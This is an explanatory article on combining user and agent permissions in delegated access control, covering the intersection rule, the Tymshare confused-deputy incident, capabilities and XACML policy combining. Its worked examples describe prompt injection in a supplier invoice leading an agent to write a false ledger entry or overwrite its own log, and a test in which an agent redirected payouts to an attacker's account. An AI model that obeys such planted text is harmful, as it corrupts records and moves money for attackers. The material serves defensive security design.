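# Combining User and Agent Permissions in Delegated Access Control

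## Users, agents and the permissions each holds

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what to which resource. For example, a file system may stop a user from opening another person's folder, and a bank's system may let a clerk look up an account but not close it. For most of its history, the field dealt with people and with programs whose steps a programmer had fixed in advance. An agent built on a language model instead receives a goal from a user and chooses the steps itself, such as which documents to open, which tools to call and whom to email. Each step needs a permission, which the user, the agent or both may hold. Under a widely used rule, the agent may take the step only if both hold the permission.

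A principal is a party whose rights a system checks. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder define it as the entity that receives authorizations and "thus the unit of accountability". A user, a service and an agent can each be a principal. Accountability matters as much as authorization in this definition, because if two parties share one principal, nobody can tell from the record which of them acted.

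A permission is a right to perform one operation on one resource, sometimes under conditions. Reading a ledger and writing to it require separate permissions. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish permission from availability, since an agent can call a tool on its list without necessarily being permitted to.

Permissions have no effect until some component checks them. The enforcement point intercepts each request and applies the access decision, which a separate decision point often makes based on the policy. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, gives a gateway in front of a service as a typical enforcement point. Separating enforcement from decisions lets a security team manage policy centrally while developers work on the application.

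Many services that agents can reach have no working access check. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, cite a May 2026 measurement of 7,973 live remote servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. About 41% of the servers exposed tools without authentication. Some operators may want to allow anonymous callers, but a server that cannot identify a caller cannot apply any rule about that caller's rights.

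Under the long-standing principle of least privilege, each principal should get only the permissions its job needs, so that an error or a break-in does limited damage. A designer can read an ordinary program's code and list those needs. Wei and Xiong argue that the principle is harder to apply to agents because an agent's needs depend on a plan it has not yet made. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service. The user gets a report either way, but using the hosted service discloses the records to another party. An administrator who writes the permissions beforehand must either guess the plan or allow for several.

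### Roles, attributes and relationships

Organizations rarely write out permissions person by person. They use one of three models, or a mixture.

Role-based access control attaches permissions to job functions. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) describes a scheme in which administrators assign permissions and users to roles, and users receive the permissions of the roles they hold. A new accountant gets the accountant role and can work in the ledger the same day. When she moves to sales, an administrator removes the role and she loses its permissions. Roles can also be mutually exclusive, so a company can bar anyone who requests expenditures from approving them.

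Attribute-based access control tests a rule against facts about the requester, the resource, the operation and sometimes the circumstances, such as the time or place. NIST's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*, written for US federal agencies, gives the example of a hospital rule that lets all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department view the records of heart patients. The rule doesn't list nurses by name, so a nurse who transfers out loses access once the department attribute changes, without any change to the rule.

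Relationship-based access control derives permissions from links between users and things. *Zanzibar*, by Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, describes how Google uses this approach for Drive, Calendar, YouTube and other services. Each check determines whether user U has relation R to object O. Someone who can view a folder can view a document inside it because the system follows the link from the document to its parent folder. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) extends the approach to agents by representing "this agent acts for this user" as another link in the graph.

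### Three ways to give an agent access

The quickest arrangement is to give the agent its own service account, with rights broad enough for every job it might do and every user it might serve. The resource then checks only the agent's account. An employee without access to payroll can reach it through an agent that has access, because the payroll system receives a valid request from an authorized principal. A program that has more than one source of authority and uses the wrong one is called a confused deputy.

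Accounts with broad permissions also tend to gain more over time. Microsoft's July 2026 security guidance describes a team that gives an agent a general "Reader" role because the first use looks read-only. The workflow then expands to fixing the problems the agent finds, which requires write access, and the team grants more than it meant to. If several agents share one secret, the log doesn't show which one acted either. Microsoft recommends keeping the agent account but narrowing it, with a dedicated identity, a named human owner, roles sized to single tasks, and a log that also records the user the agent acted for.

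With impersonation, the agent instead presents the user's own credential and acts as the user. This solves the payroll problem, since the agent can't reach anything the user can't. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard for exchanging one security credential for another, specifies that the impersonator receives all the user's rights within some defined context and is "indistinguishable" from the user in that context.

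In a May 2026 post about agents, the enterprise software company Red Hat gives two objections to impersonation. An agent holding a user's whole credential can do everything the credential allows, most of which is unnecessary for the task, and so can an attacker who takes over the agent. If the agent calls other agents, all of their actions appear under the user's name.

When an agent impersonates a user, its excess rights are easier to fix than the unclear record of who acted. Jones and colleagues note that an operator can limit impersonation in scope, in time or even to a single use, but these limits do not help distinguish the agent's actions from the user's in the log. South points out that services today often log an agent's call exactly as they would log the user's own. If a false entry appears in the accounts, the user cannot show that the agent wrote it, and an auditor cannot rule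 out that the user wrote it and blamed the agent. Agents that operate a browser by clicking and typing are a particularly hard case, because they work through the user's screen and bypass the access checks on a service's programming interface.

Under delegation, the agent acts for the user but keeps a separate identity, and each request names both. The access token, the credential that the agent presents to the resource, usually contains both names, so the enforcement point can check and log both principals. Ibrahim and Li require this of any agent system. They say that agents should not impersonate users, and that every action must pass a check against both the agent's own identity and the authority it holds by delegation at that moment.

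Delegation is the better basis, mainly because it is the only one of these arrangements designed to record the user and the agent separately. But a request that names both involves two sets of permissions, and the system still needs a way to combine them to decide how much the agent may do.

### The intersection rule

The usual way is to allow only what both sets contain. An agent acting for a user may perform an action if the user has permission for it and the agent does too. Let U stand for the user's rights and A for the agent's ceiling, the most that the agent may do for anyone:

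**effective = U ∩ A**

The symbol ∩ means the intersection of two sets, the items that appear in both. The left side is the effective permissions, what a request may do once the system has combined the rules. The result can never be larger than either set, so a user with broad rights does not necessarily pass them all to the agent. The agent's ceiling only limits permissions, so even a high ceiling gives the user no new ones.

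Red Hat built a demonstration of the rule in which each department has its own permissions. A user, Bob, belongs to Finance and Admin, so he can open three of the five documents on his own: the financial report, the admin policies and a summary open to everyone. He then delegates to a summarizing agent that can have at most Finance and Engineering permissions. They share only Finance, so together they can open the financial report and the public summary. They cannot open the admin policies because the agent lacks Admin permission, or the engineering roadmap because Bob lacks Engineering permission. Another agent can have permissions for every department, but it still cannot open the human resources guidelines for Bob, because he cannot open them himself.

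The demonstration also refuses any agent request not made on behalf of a user. In the formula, U is then empty, so the intersection is too. This is strict, because a service that runs a nightly job for no particular person needs its own authority from outside the rule.

In Red Hat's design, the infrastructure around the agents carries the credentials and checks permissions; the agents do neither. The limit on an agent's access therefore holds even if the agent misbehaves, provided that every request passes through an enforcement point.

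### Alice and her invoice agent

Suppose Alice works in a company's accounts department. She may read and write to the ledger, read payroll and approve payments. She uses an agent to process supplier invoices. At most, the agent may read and write to the ledger, read contracts and send email.

| Permission | Alice (U) | Invoice agent (A) | Agent acting for Alice (U ∩ A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the ledger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
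| Write to the ledger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read payroll | Yes | No | No |
| Approve payments | Yes | No | No |
| Read contracts | No | Yes | No |
| Send email | No | Yes | No |

When acting for Alice, the agent can only read and write the ledger. Some of the exclusions are clearly welcome. For example, an agent that could both enter an invoice and approve its payment would combine two powers that many companies keep separate even among their staff. Other exclusions may be a nuisance. The agent cannot email a supplier about a missing invoice number because this system gives Alice no permission to send email, and somebody will eventually ask an administrator to expand her permissions so that the agent can.

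Now take four requests that the agent might make while working for her.

- **The payroll request.** The agent tries to read payroll. Alice has that right and the agent's ceiling leaves it out.
- **The contracts request.** The agent tries to read a supplier's contract to check a price. Its ceiling includes contracts, but Alice may not read them.
- **The false entry.** An invoice contains a line of text telling the reader to record a larger sum than the supplier is owed. The agent treats the text as an instruction and writes the false figure into the ledger. Hiding commands in material that an agent will read is called prompt injection. Both Alice and the agent have permission to write to the ledger.
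- **The late write.** Alice changes jobs and an administrator removes her right to write to the ledger. Five minutes later the agent, still working through her invoices, makes an entry.

Whether the late write is allowed depends on which version of Alice's rights the enforcement point checks. Pang and colleagues describe a similar problem at Google. Someone removes a reader from a document, and a colleague then adds new material to it. If the system checks an out-of-date access list, the removed reader can see the new material. A formula such as U ∩ A doesn't specify how current U must be, so the system's designers have to decide that separately.

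These requests raise two questions. The first is what the intersection rule prevents, and the false entry is already a reason to doubt that it prevents everything a company would care about. The second is whether an outsider, such as an auditor or a regulator, can establish from records, perhaps months later, that the agent stayed within its rights. Correct-looking accounts would not establish this because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, an agent can complete its task successfully and still exceed its authority along the way. A log may not help either. Microsoft describes investigations that have records of which tool an agent called but still stall because nobody can work out who authorized the call or whether it was within the intended scope. For the late write, the auditor would need to know what Alice was allowed to do at the minute of the entry, and would need some reason to believe the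 time recorded in the log.

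## The confused deputy problem

Designers often present the intersection rule as a cure for the confused deputy problem, so the incident that gave the problem its name is a good test of the rule. It happened around 1977 at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Hardy published the story in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988 and called it nearly true, with inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler ran with the permissions of whoever started it, so it could write to that user's files.

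The staff also had the compiler collect statistics about which language features people used and write them to a file called STAT in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its own directory.

SYSX also contained BILL, which held the company's billing information. A user learned the file's name and told the compiler to write debugging output to it. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing, and the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the license. The debugging output overwrote the billing information, and Tymshare lost the data.

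Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and the license, and had no way to indicate which one it meant to use for a given write. It needed the license for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output. The operating system accepted either for both. In the notation of the previous section, the compiler had the union of the two sets:

**effective = U ∪ own authority**

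### Why the obvious fixes failed

Hardy considers and rejects several ways for the compiler to check the file name before writing. Refusing files in other directories would stop users from sending output where they had good reason to want it. Refusing files in SYSX would have required the programmer to foresee a directory that didn't exist when the output code was written, and could also block users with legitimate access to it. Refusing BILL by name would leave the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever the staff added another.

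The output code was correct until the staff granted the license for an unrelated purpose, and they could have noticed the problem only by examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Tymshare's general rules for opening files had the same problem. Each new clause that allowed access created security holes in previously secure programs, and each new restriction broke working ones. When Hardy last wrote the rules down, they contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

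Tymshare then added a "switch hats" system call, which let the compiler select one of its two authorities before opening a file. This solves the case of BILL, because the request to open BILL fails if the compiler selects the user's authority for debugging output. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and some authorities had nothing to do with files. Hardy's colleagues found no obvious way to generalize the call, and the changes spread through the system.

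*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls authority ambient when a program exercises it without selecting it, and compares it to a door that opens, without a key, for anyone entitled to enter. When a Unix program opens a file, for example, it supplies the file's name but no credential, and the system checks whether any authority the program holds allows the access. Switching hats was an attempt to make the program choose which authority to use.

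### The intersection rule applied to the compiler

Suppose the user may write only to her own files. The compiler needs to write debugging output to one of those files and statistics to STAT, but it must not write debugging output to BILL. Whether the intersection rule gives the right result depends on which permissions count as the compiler's.

An administrator might intersect the user's permissions with those the compiler actually holds, which cover the files in SYSX. The user has no permissions for those files, so the intersection is empty. This protects BILL, but it also prevents the compiler from writing the statistics or the debugging output.

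Alternatively, the administrator might use a ceiling that covers all users' files. Intersecting it with this user's rights leaves her own files, so the compiler can write her debugging output but can't overwrite BILL. The user has no right to write to STAT, so the compiler's permission to record statistics there still has to come from outside the rule.

| How the system combines permissions | Debugging output to the user's file | Statistics to STAT | Debugging output to BILL |
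|---|---|---|---|
| Union of the user's rights and the compiler's own authority, as at Tymshare | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Intersection of the user's rights and the compiler's own authority | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Intersection of the user's rights and a ceiling | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Intersection with a ceiling for the user's requests, own authority for statistics | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

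A service's ceiling and its own authority are easy to confuse because both can appear as a list of permissions attached to the service. The service can use a permission in its ceiling only when the calling user also has it, but it can use a permission in its own authority for any user, including one who lacks it.

The arrangement in the last row handles every write correctly, but only if the system knows which writes are for the user and which are for the compiler's own duties. The system still needs to know this if the compiler's own authority is narrowed from all of SYSX to STAT alone, because a user could name STAT as the debugging file and destroy the statistics. Hardy warns anyone attempting a solution that STAT needs protection too. In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (Miller, 2026), a mailing-list thread, the security researcher Alan Karp says that least privilege solves other problems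 and has nothing to do with this one. His claim is a little strong, since losing the statistics is better than losing the bills, but the flaw remains.

Each request must therefore identify whose authority it uses when it reaches the enforcement point, much as the switch-hats call did. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) claims that limiting an agent to the intersection of the rights along its chain of delegators rules out confused deputies by design. This holds for the BILL case, but a service that also has duties of its own needs an exception to the intersection, which a user can try to misuse.

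Some recent definitions don't allow for such duties. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy as a case where a user lacks a permission, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the permission as a result. The paper's example is BILL, but the ordinary statistics write also meets all four conditions, so the definition, taken literally, counts it as an attack. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a similar test, which an agent would fail by recording an employee's request in a log that the employee can't edit.

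*Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (Gallo, 2026) allows for the exception. It represents a program's run as a graph in which arrows lead from causes to effects, and gives every event a set of permissions. An ordinary event may have only the permissions that all of its immediate causes share. Gallo proves that if every step from a request to its effect is ordinary, the effect cannot use a permission that the request lacked, however many steps lie between them. This holds only if the graph includes all the relevant causes. A system that legitimately needs to combine authority, as in the statistics write, must represent this as a separate, explicitly authorized event. The theorem does not cover such events, so someone still has to judge each one on its merits.

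### Capabilities

Hardy's own solution was to replace file names with capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and authorizes its use. The staff would give the compiler a capability for STAT. A user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it. The compiler would write statistics through its own capability and debugging output through the user's.

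The attack on BILL then fails because the compiler does not accept file names, and a user who can't write to BILL cannot give the compiler a capability for it. STAT is safe for the same reason. The compiler also does not need to switch between its own authority and the user's, since choosing which reference to write through also chooses the authority.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro wrote partly to refute the belief that capabilities and access control lists are equivalent. The belief comes from a table of permissions with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. An access control list stores a column with the resource, and a list of capabilities stores a row with the program. Both record the same permissions, but Miller and colleagues point out that the table doesn't show how a program refers to a resource or how permissions change over time.

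With access lists, a program refers to a resource by a name that anyone can use, and the permission comes from elsewhere. The program can therefore combine a name from one party with a permission from another, as happened with BILL. In the systems that Miller and colleagues favor, nobody can refer to a resource without also having authority over it, a property they call "no designation without authority". Every request to use a resource then comes with the permission to do so, and the deputy can tell from the request what the permission is for.

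Requiring programs to select their authority is a weaker safeguard. Miller and colleagues describe a program that holds a separate key for each purpose but, when it reaches a locked door, tries them all until one works. The program has no ambient authority but is still open to attack. They also say that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs.

Hardy reports that capabilities were practical. The finished systems were usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. Colleagues had feared that capabilities would fill most of the storage.

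Even so, a capability system can contain a confused deputy. In *Confused deputy* (Karp, 2026), another mailing-list thread, William Leslie describes a simple way to create one, in which the deputy puts its capabilities in a table and lets the client choose among them. Miller replies that the argument of *Capability Myths Demolished* covers deputies that refer to resources only through capabilities, and concedes that many normal deputies don't meet this "severe" restriction. For a formal treatment, Miller refers Karp to earlier work, including *Patterns of Safe Collaboration* (Spiessens, 2007). Spiessens built a tool that calculates how far a designer must restrict each component's behavior to keep a system safe.

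### What capabilities provably prevent

In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk give what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from confused deputy attacks. They use a small programming language in which every memory location has an owner and code may write to a location only if it has at least the owner's level of authority. A program combines low-authority code supplied by an attacker with the deputy's high-authority code.

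Let r be a location that the attacker wants to change, and let v be its value when the program ends. The program is free from confused-deputy attacks if, for every such r and whatever code the attacker supplied, at least one of these conditions holds:

- **No control.** Every other choice of attacker code would also have left v in r.
- **Direct write.** Some code running with only the attacker's authority could have put v in r.

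If the attacker can't affect the result, there is no attack, and if the attacker could have produced the result alone, they didn't need a deputy. The definition concerns only the final values, so it covers any influence over the deputy, including influence that doesn't involve a file name.

This definition is too strict on its own. Rajani and colleagues use a simplified version of Hardy's story in which the compiler writes the bill, and a user who submits a longer program legitimately changes it. They therefore let a programmer mark part of the deputy's code as endorsed, meaning that it is meant to act on outside influence, and they exempt that part from the definition. Hardy's statistics would need the same exemption because they depend on the user's program. Endorsement resembles a deliberate use of the deputy's own authority, and in both cases the programmer has to decide which code should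 be allowed to do it.

Ordinary access control gives no protection against confused-deputy attacks in this model. Capabilities stop the attack on the compiler, but Rajani and colleagues construct three others that still succeed:

- **Value attack.** The deputy copies a value from a location the attacker can write to into one that only the deputy can write to. The attacker chooses the value and leaves the destination alone. Rajani and colleagues compare this to an attack on a database through a web server.
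- **Implicit influence.** The deputy writes either 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a true-or-false setting that the attacker controls.
- **Initial heap attack.** When the program starts, its memory already contains a capability for a protected location. The deputy fetches the capability and writes a value chosen by the attacker through it.

In all three, the deputy already has the capability, so the attacker never needs to supply one.

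Rajani and colleagues then prove that capabilities prevent every attack under two restrictions. Outside endorsed code, the deputy's program must contain no capability for a protected location that the attacker wants to change, and the initial memory must contain none either. A deputy that meets these restrictions never writes to such a location except through endorsed code. This makes the theorem less reassuring, and Rajani and colleagues say that the restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

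Their alternative is to track provenance, the sources that have influenced each value. The system labels a value with the authority level of its least trusted source. A constant in the program gets the highest label, and a value read from a location the attacker owns gets the attacker's label. Before a write, the system compares the location's owner with the labels of both the value and the reference to the location. If either label is too low, the system blocks the write unless the code is endorsed.

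A version that tracks only direct copying stops the value attack and the initial heap attack. It misses the attacker's influence in the 41-or-42 case, because both numbers are constants in the deputy's own code and get the highest label. Full tracking also labels the choice between them, because every write the deputy makes while running code it reached because of the attacker's setting inherits that setting's low label. Rajani and colleagues prove that full tracking prevents all confused-deputy attacks in their language without the two restrictions.

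Full tracking slows programs down and blocks some harmless ones. Five of the paper's ten example programs contain an attack. Full tracking blocks all five attacks but also two of the harmless programs, while ordinary access control lets all ten run. A newer approach, *Type-Confusion Security* (2026), defines an attack as a call to a trusted function from a context less trusted than the function accepts, and proves that programs which pass its type checks are free of such attacks.

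The 2016 results concern unauthorized writes. A user who gets an agent to read payroll for her also exploits a confused deputy, but the definition doesn't cover reading. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves a related limit on capabilities for leaks. If an agent is authorized to send data to a destination that outsiders can observe, no monitor that ignores the content and quantity of the data can prevent a leak there.

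### Agents as deputies

An agent built on a language model receives file names, account numbers and addresses as text from its user, documents and tool outputs. It then calls a tool, often with a credential that none of those sources has.

Alice's invoice agent can reproduce the Tymshare incident almost exactly. Suppose the agent keeps a processing log that it may write to but Alice may not. A supplier's invoice contains a request to save a copy under the log's file name. If the agent makes every write with one broad credential, the copy replaces the log. If the system instead applies the intersection rule and treats the save as a request made for Alice, the save fails because she may not write to the log. The code around the model should decide whether a write is made for Alice or for the agent itself. If the model decided, the text that supplied the file name could also lead it to label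 the write as the agent's own.

The union of permissions can be much larger for an agent than it was for the compiler. *Security Like It's 1977* (Semgrep, 2026) describes a client connected to separate servers for files, a database, email and a command shell. The model can use all four servers' tools at any time, so text in an email can lead it to run a shell command. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists other differences from Hardy's case. The agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, authority passes through several people and services, and the hostile request is hidden in content instead of arriving as an explicit call. The request can also come from another agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them, so an agent without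 a permission may ask one that has it.

Common development tools leave the problem to whoever builds the agent. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to connect models to tools. All of them let a developer limit which tools or actions an agent can use. Mellafe Zuvic calls this capability gating, using "capability" much more loosely than Hardy does. None checks by default whether the particular values in a call are authorized. In a test with a simulated payment service, LangChain carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, because the account number had the right format and nothing checked whose it was.

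Mellafe Zuvic adds a check that compares each value with an operator-written list that the model can't change. It blocked the payout and all 48 calls designed to get around it. This kind of check can stop a value attack if the operator knows the acceptable values beforehand, as with payout accounts. It would help less with the false entry in Alice's ledger, since nobody can list the correct total of an invoice that hasn't arrived. An upper limit on the amount would still allow a smaller fraud.

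David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" because they don't separate instructions from data. He favors a proposal to reduce a model's privileges to those of any party whose content it processes. This coarse form of provenance tracking would stop the false entry, because a supplier has no right to write to the ledger, but it would also stop the agent from entering any invoice it had read. The company would have to endorse some route from invoices to the ledger, such as a form with fixed fields that a person approves.

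### Access lists or capabilities

A good defense of access lists is that a service doesn't have to use its own permissions for a user's request. David Chadwick made this case to Karp (2022) in a mailing-list debate about digital credentials. In Chadwick's design, the enforcement point passes the decision point the user's credentials, never its own. If the user isn't allowed to write to BILL, the request fails. Karp agrees that a deputy without permissions of its own can't be confused, but replies that Hardy's compiler needs the user's permissions for one file and its own for another.

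In a further message, Karp explains that a service is safe if it sends its requests one at a time, each with the right credential. For speed or reliability, however, it may combine several requests into one call. The decision point then receives the user's credential and the service's together, with nothing to show which belongs to which file, and may let the user's output overwrite the billing file. Karp adds that a system that does keep each credential with its file is already close to a capability system. The two sides are closer here than they sound, because a well-built intersection rule must also match each part of a request to the authority behind it.

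Access lists are also easier to administer in some ways. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that access lists appeal to administrators because they can list people they know and can reason about. An auditor can read one list to see who can write to the ledger. When Alice changes jobs, an administrator can remove her from that list without tracing every reference she has handed out.

Miller and colleagues answer two long-standing criticisms of capabilities, that nobody can take them back and that nobody can stop them from spreading. To keep access revocable, the owner can hand out a reference to an intermediary that forwards requests to the resource, and later tell the intermediary to stop. To limit spreading, a system can control which programs can pass capabilities to each other, separately from whether they can exchange data. Both methods work, but someone has to build the intermediaries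 and boundaries before handing out access.

Defenders of capabilities can say that the attacks Rajani and colleagues found are a different problem. Karp defines a confused deputy as one that "uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else". In a value attack, the deputy chooses the resource, and the attacker affects only what the deputy writes to it. By Karp's definition, capabilities still prevent the confusion they were meant to prevent. This is a fair reply about Hardy's compiler, but it doesn't help a company whose ledger contains a false figure because of a value attack.

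The stronger argument for capabilities is that programmers don't have to guess what a name refers to or whose permission should apply. Agents can lose much of this advantage. An agent with many tools resembles Leslie's deputy with its table of capabilities, and any text the agent reads may influence which tool it picks. Capabilities help most when the agent receives only a few, chosen for the current task by something other than the model.

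## Computing the intersection with roles, attributes and relationships

The formula U ∩ A takes two sets of permissions, but few organizations store permissions that way. They store roles, attribute rules, or relationships between people and resources, so a system must work out the permissions from these before comparing them. Many mistakes come from comparing the stored forms directly.

### Roles

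To apply the intersection rule to roles, the system takes the union of the permissions in the user's active roles to get U. It does the same with the agent's roles to get A, and keeps the permissions that are in both sets.

Many systems let people switch roles on and off, so only active roles count. Suppose Alice also has a role for covering the payroll desk during holidays. While that role is off, its permissions aren't part of U, and the agent can't use them on her behalf.

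Alice's usual permissions come from the role Accountant, and the agent's come from the role InvoiceBot. Both roles include permission to read the ledger and to write to it, so the agent can do both for Alice. A system that intersected the role names instead of their permissions would find no match between {Accountant} and {InvoiceBot} and refuse every request.

If a role name means the same thing for both principals, comparing names never allows too much, since both have every permission in a role they share. But it allows too little when they get the same permission through different roles. The bigger danger is that an administrator who sees the agent failing may give it the Accountant role to make the names match, which adds payroll and payments to the agent's maximum permissions. Names from separate systems can also match even though the permissions differ. For example, "Reader" might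 cover one folder in one system and a whole drive in another.

Red Hat's demonstration could safely compare department names because users and agents were assigned departments from the same list, and each restricted document belonged to one department. Few companies have such a simple arrangement. Roles are also too coarse to decide many individual requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of a "support assistant" role, whose permissions should depend on the user, the customer, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data.

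### Attributes and deny rules

An attribute rule can cover documents that nobody has written yet, so the system has no complete list of permissions to look up. Instead, it treats each policy as a predicate, a test that a request passes or fails, and allows a request if it passes both Alice's policy and the agent's. The allowed requests are the intersection of the requests that pass each policy, so the formula still holds.

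Most policies contain rules that forbid things as well as rules that allow them. Let Allow_U be the requests that match Alice's allow rules, and Deny_U the requests that match her deny rules. Under default deny, the system refuses any request that matches no rule. Under deny-overrides, it also refuses a request that matches both an allow rule and a deny rule. Alice's rights are therefore Allow_U − Deny_U, the first set with the members of the second removed. The agent's ceiling has the same form, so:

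**effective = (Allow_U − Deny_U) ∩ (Allow_A − Deny_A)**

A request belongs to this set if it is in Allow_U and in Allow_A, and is in neither Deny_U nor Deny_A. Grouping these conditions differently gives:

**effective = (Allow_U ∩ Allow_A) − (Deny_U ∪ Deny_A)**

The user and the agent must each have an allow rule that covers the request, but a deny rule for either one blocks it. Suppose Alice may not make entries for a supplier that her brother owns, and the agent may not make entries in a closed accounting year. When the agent works for Alice, both bans apply. If a programmer mistakenly intersected the deny rules too, the system would block only entries that were both for that supplier and in a closed year.

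The two policies can have different authors. Alice's manager may decide what she can do, while a security team sets the agent's maximum permissions. *A Modular Approach to Composing Access Control Policies*, by Bonatti, De Capitani di Vimercati and Samarati, criticized earlier approaches for assuming a single, complete specification. Separate policies are easier to maintain, but the system then has to handle cases in which only one author wrote a rule.

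### Gaps and errors in a policy

XACML 3.0, a policy language that the standards body OASIS adopted in 2013, has four possible decisions: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (no policy covers the request) and Indeterminate (an error occurred, such as a network failure or a missing attribute). A combining algorithm turns the decisions of several policies into one.

Deny-overrides does not compute the intersection of Alice's policy and her agent's, even though it returns Deny if either policy does. It returns Permit if one policy permits a request and the other is NotApplicable, so an agent whose policy has no rule about payroll would get all of Alice's access to payroll.

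An error can have the same effect. Suppose the agent's policy has a single rule, which allows ledger writes if the agent has passed a security review, and the review database is down. XACML marks the result as Indeterminate{P}, meaning the policy could have returned Permit but not Deny. Deny-overrides then returns Permit if Alice's policy does, so the agent can write to the ledger even though the system couldn't look up its review.

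An administrator can get a true intersection by combining the rules in three layers:

1. Within each principal's policy, deny-overrides applies that principal's own deny rules.
2. Around each policy, an algorithm called deny-unless-permit turns every result except Permit into Deny.
3. Across the two policies, deny-overrides returns Permit only if both results are Permit.

The middle layer can't replace the inner one, because deny-unless-permit returns Permit if any rule permits the request, even if another rule denies it.

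OASIS's *XACML 3.0 Additional Combining Algorithms Profile Version 1.0* (2014) defines a more direct method, on-permit-apply-second. If the first policy permits the request, the result is whatever the second policy returns. The method allows a request only if both policies do, although OASIS designed it for attaching a condition to a policy.

| User's policy | Agent's policy | Deny-overrides alone | Three layers | On-permit-apply-second |
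|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Permit | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Permit | NotApplicable | Permit | Deny | NotApplicable |
| Permit | Error in an allow rule | Permit | Deny | Indeterminate |
| Deny | Permit | Deny | Deny | NotApplicable |

The last column is safe only if the enforcement point is deny-biased, OASIS's term for refusing every decision except Permit. The standard also describes a permit-biased enforcement point, which refuses only Deny and so would allow the request in the bottom row, although Alice's own policy denies it. The standard doesn't define how an enforcement point with neither bias behaves when the decision is NotApplicable or Indeterminate.

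By default, XACML treats a missing attribute as an empty collection of values rather than an error, so a rule that looks for a particular value doesn't match. This is harmless in an allow rule, where the agent gets less access, but it can remove the protection a deny rule provides. If a request to make an entry for the brother's company lacks the attribute that identifies the supplier's owner, the ban doesn't match, and Alice's general permission to write to the ledger applies. The three layers don't help because no error has occurred. If the policy's author sets the MustBePresent option, the missing attribute causes an error, and the three layers refuse the request.

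Someone can also leave an attribute out of a request on purpose. *PTaCL* (2011), which introduced a simpler policy language than XACML, calls this an attribute-hiding attack and warns that any attribute-based system might be vulnerable to it. An agent that fills in its own requests could omit an attribute by accident, with the same effect. The safest remedy is for the enforcement point to get the important attributes from a source the agent doesn't control.

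*Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance* (Griesmayer and Morisset, 2013) describes a tool that tests whether an attacker can gain access under a policy by withholding information. The tool first searches for a counterexample, a case in which the attack succeeds, and then for a formal proof that the policy resists such attacks.

Refusing every request that involves an error is safe but can stop harmless work. *Canonical Completeness in Lattice-Based Languages for Attribute-Based Access Control* (2017) proposes that when the system can't determine whether a policy covers a request, it should work out the decision for both cases and keep the set of results. An enforcement point could then allow the request if every decision in the set is Permit. The paper also criticizes XACML for using Indeterminate both for errors and, in one combining algorithm, for cases where more than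 one policy applies.

### Payment limits and the office network

Suppose the company now lets the invoice agent approve small payments. Alice can approve payments of up to 5,000, and the agent up to 2,000. A payment of x passes both tests if x ≤ 5,000 and x ≤ 2,000, which simplifies to x ≤ 2,000. The smaller limit always applies, so if the company raised the agent's limit to 10,000, the agent could approve only up to Alice's limit of 5,000.

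This works only if both limits measure the same thing. If Alice's limit of 5,000 applies to the daily total and the agent's limit of 2,000 applies to each payment, the system must check both limits and keep a running total. Three payments of 1,900 would each be within the agent's limit, but the third would bring the day's total to 5,700 and exceed Alice's. The total must also include payments Alice makes herself.

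This is harder when several agents work at once. Wei and Xiong point out that two agents with permission for one purchase each will make two purchases. If both agents check Alice's remaining allowance at the same moment and find 2,000, each could approve a payment of 1,900. They propose that the system reserve the money in a single step that no other request can interrupt before allowing a payment.

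Conditions about a user's circumstances can become ambiguous when an agent acts for the user. Suppose Alice may write to the ledger only from the office network. She is in the office, but her agent runs in a data center elsewhere. The rule was clear when Alice's own computer sent every request, but now it can be read in at least two ways. If it applies to the machine that sends the request, the agent fails the test, as will every agent that runs outside the office. If it applies to Alice's location, the agent passes while she is in the office but fails if she goes home and leaves it running.

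The intersection rule doesn't determine which reading is correct, because the two readings are different versions of U. The company has to choose based on why it made the location rule. If it wanted to keep the ledger's data inside the building, the location of the sending machine matters. If it wanted evidence that the person asking was Alice, and not somebody with her stolen password, her location matters and the system needs a reliable way to establish it.

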